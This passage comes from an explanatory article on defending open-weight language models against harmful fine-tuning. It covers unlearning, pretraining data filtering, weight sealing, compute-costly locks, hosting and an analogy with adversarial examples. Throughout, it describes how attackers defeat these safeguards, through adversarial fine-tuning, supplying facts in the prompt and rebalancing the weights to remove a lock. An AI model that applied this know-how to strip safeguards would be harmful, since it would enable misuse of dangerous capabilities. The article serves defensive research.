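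At the strongest setting, the repaired models were as hard to retrain as models built from perfectly filtered data. Producing them took 60–80% of the compute of full retraining, and Lee and colleagues had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. However, these figures come from small models and from capabilities with clear boundaries. On hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the method slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

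Using most of the compute of a second pretraining run would be hard to justify for a large model. But many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and for them the unlearning step adds little compute.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also prevent the model from learning the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. Their pipeline searches each document for terms on a list and passes any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. A stricter version removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

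"Deep Ignorance" reports on several models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did as well on unrelated tests as the one trained on unfiltered data, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The post-training safeguards tested alongside them failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result. At the highest learning rate they tried, the strictly filtered model reached 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions after an average of 126 steps. That is more than the 66 steps for TAR and 23 for plain unlearning at the same rate, but far fewer than 10,000. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest option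 scores 46% on the full test. If Rosati and colleagues used the full test, some of the improvement they measured may have come from better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that other attacks might work better than theirs.

A model can be slow to relearn something it still knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that complete filtering makes the weights statistically independent of the removed data but does not determine how quickly they can learn it later. The paper describes a single pass over the query and key weights that makes the unfiltered model relearn the data more slowly than the filtered model learns it. The pass uses no data or training and leaves the model's function unchanged. The unfiltered model therefore still knows everything it did before, and ranking models by relearning speed can depend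 on a weight symmetry. A fair comparison would first put both models into a form that trains well.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that filtering has more effect in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine. This figure measures how little medical ability the models gained from pretraining, so it is not a locking factor.

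*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on protein sequences with all viral proteins and their relatives removed. Again, filtering had a greater effect on larger models, but fine-tuning on the removed families restored almost all the lost performance. Larger models took more compute to restore.

Developers can combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical research text as well as an unfiltered model, the suppressed billion-weight model had to train on more than 20 times as many tokens of such text as a model trained with filtering alone.

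All these methods depend on finding the right text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. They favour steering the unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, so that the developer can remove it later. This method can work even when some harmful examples are unlabelled, and they cite a version that still worked when the developer had found only half of them.

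Even a perfect filter cannot stop someone from supplying the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models answered biology questions about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text, reduced the models' ability to use such passages. No combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

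Filtering training data also seems to work better for some capabilities than others. It has worked for broad scientific fields, but Casper and colleagues report that it did not produce durable safeguards against toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, or knowledge of narrower scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues also doubt that a filter could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, because both require much the same skills.

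After filtering, an attacker therefore has to teach the model the knowledge instead of recovering it, which takes longer but is still possible. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training data. The WMDP data and tests, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. A locking factor measured in GPU-hours does not include this expense.

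Filtering and distillation after unlearning both change what the model can do, so neither is a weight lock. They are useful only for capabilities the developer is willing to lose. A company that wants to publish an excellent medical model and stop competitors from adapting it can't use either method, because the model needs its medical knowledge.

### Sealing the weights

An attacker cannot rebalance weights without reading them, so the developer could publish an encrypted file that opens only on approved hardware. The user's chip would first prove to a key server that it is genuine and running the approved program, a process called hardware attestation. It would then receive the key, decrypt the weights in protected memory and return only the model's answers.

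Cryptographers have also studied methods that do not depend on a trusted chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Functional encryption provides keys that reveal one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Obfuscation would turn the model into a program that anyone can run but nobody can usefully reverse-engineer.

Trusted hardware is the most practical of these, because the chip still does ordinary arithmetic once it has the key. But users need a supported chip, and the weights are only as safe as the chip's design and the manufacturer's keys. An attacker who owns the machine can probe it for months. The cryptographic methods replace simple arithmetic with much longer calculations and still require too much computation for routine use with large language models. Rosati and colleagues mention hardware attestation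 and functional encryption only as directions for future research.

Sealing also removes most of the benefits of open release. Users could still run the model on their own premises, which protects their data, but they could not inspect, adapt or move it freely. A seal does not protect the model's outputs either, so a well-funded attacker could still use them to distil a new model.

### Making recovery expensive

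DLR-Lock, by Sakamoto and colleagues, leaves the weights readable and the capability intact, but replaces each feed-forward block with a deep stack of thin layers that takes a lot of computing resources to train. This is intended to make it difficult to convert the model back to ordinary blocks, which they estimate takes about as much compute as building the lock did.

R is then no longer close to zero, but the defender has to use roughly one GPU-hour on locking for each GPU-hour the attacker needs for recovery. Encryption favours the defender far more, because adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost nothing to the work of someone who has the key.

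Cryptographers can often also show that breaking a scheme would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. None of the weight locks described so far has such a proof. One would be difficult to construct because a person adapting a language model can settle for any weights that work about as well as the originals, whereas a codebreaker usually learns nothing from an almost correct key. A proof would have to show that none of these alternative sets of weights, nor the originals, can be found easily.

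### Keeping the weights on a server

A developer that hosts the model can change its safeguards after seeing an attack, so it does not have to commit to one defence in advance. The attacker also never gets the weights. Casper and colleagues add that the developer can check who its customers are.

Hosting a model doesn't always prevent retraining, because some companies let customers fine-tune the models they host. The customer's data then change the weights on the company's machines. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have shown tampering through such services. The company can at least inspect the data and test or delete the resulting model, which nobody can do for a published model.

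Staged release is a compromise in which the developer offers partial access first, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts the safeguards before publishing the weights. This gives the developer several extra chances to respond, but publishing the weights is still as irreversible as in any other open release.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the developer of a hosted model could filter sensitive knowledge out of it, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let only trusted users' requests draw on the database. The filtered model can still use passages supplied to it, which is a weakness when the weights are open but lets the developer control access when the model is hosted.

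The price of hosting is the openness itself, and users come to depend on the company to keep the service running.

### The precedent of adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers went through a similar cycle of defences and attacks. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so many defenders tried to make that gradient useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major conference, and circumvented seven.

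The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that they identified:

| Kind | How the defence disrupts the gradient | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step in the calculation has no usable slope, or gives a wrong one | Use a smooth approximation of that step |
| Stochastic | The defence randomly changes the network or the image | Average the gradient over many random draws |
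| Exploding or vanishing | The image passes through a very long chain of calculations | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

Weight locks have close counterparts to these. A barrier lock is meant to make gradients vanish or explode, and rebalancing rewrites the problem in better variables. In both fields, the defender sees gradient descent fail and concludes that the attacker will fail too, although the attacker's goal is still reachable. Rosati and colleagues cite the 2018 result as a reason not to build a lock from noisy gradients.

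The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because someone with open weights can delete the part of the model that blocks them, while the attacker of an image classifier has to work around a fixed network.

In other respects, fine-tuning a model is harder than finding an adversarial example. An adversarial example only has to produce one wrong answer, while fine-tuning has to change the model's behaviour across many inputs without ruining its other abilities. A defence can therefore try to make the model lose those abilities when someone fine-tunes it, a strategy that has no counterpart in image classification.

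Success also means something different for locks than for image defences. An attacker who alters images has to keep the changes small, so a classifier can in principle be safe against every change up to a given size. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so a lock can only increase the effort an attacker needs. A hundredfold increase would be valuable even if every attack eventually succeeded. Two of the nine image defences survived, so the precedent is a reason to test locks against adaptive attackers, but it doesn't prove that all locks will fail.

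### Accidents, attackers and added cost

The value of raising the cost of removing a lock depends on whether the lock is meant to prevent accidents or deliberate attacks, which Rosati and colleagues call the safety and security regimes. An accident might happen when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and weakens the model's refusals, or when further training reinforces unsafe behaviour because it earns a higher reward. Rosati and colleagues say that even a substantial training bill deters only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state developing weapons.

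A safeguard can be useful against accidental damage without being secure against deliberate attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested for accidental damage by fine-tuning their models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The models trained on filtered data did not regain any of the missing knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

However, a lock on all fine-tuning is a clumsy way to prevent accidents, because it protects the model's refusals by stopping the company from adapting the model at all. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their lock has this drawback and hope that later work can restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

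One argument for making deliberate attacks even modestly harder is that some attackers would give up when a standard script fails. The lock also slows more capable attackers, because they rarely succeed on the first run and each run takes longer. The delay gives others more time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a misused model might exploit.

The argument against simple locks starts with compute, which may be only a small part of an attacker's total cost. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one of their 17-hour attacks on two GPUs would cost about $100. Sakamoto and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning their locked model directly takes at least 6.4 times the compute of fine-tuning the original to the same quality.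 If the same factor applied here, the attack would cost about $650. But if the attacker also had to spend $20,000 on data, which is at the low end of what O'Brien and colleagues think possible, the extra compute would raise the total cost by less than 3%.

Cheaper computing also offsets any fixed factor over time. If the price of compute halved every two years, a factor of 6.4 would be offset in a little over five years, and the published weights would still be in circulation.

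Legitimate users, meanwhile, pay every time. If N adaptations each take c GPU-hours on the original model, a lock with factor κ adds

N × c × (κ − 1)

If a lock multiplies the compute needed for each adaptation by 6.4, then 10,000 adaptations that would normally take 10 GPU-hours each need an extra 540,000 GPU-hours in total, more than half of a million-GPU-hour pretraining run. This burden may fall most heavily on people who obey the rules, because attackers can share a recovered model, while a hospital or university that respects the licence has to keep working with the locked one.

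The developer could reduce this burden by giving approved users an unlocked version. But each unlocked copy could leak, and after one leak R is zero for everyone who can find the file.
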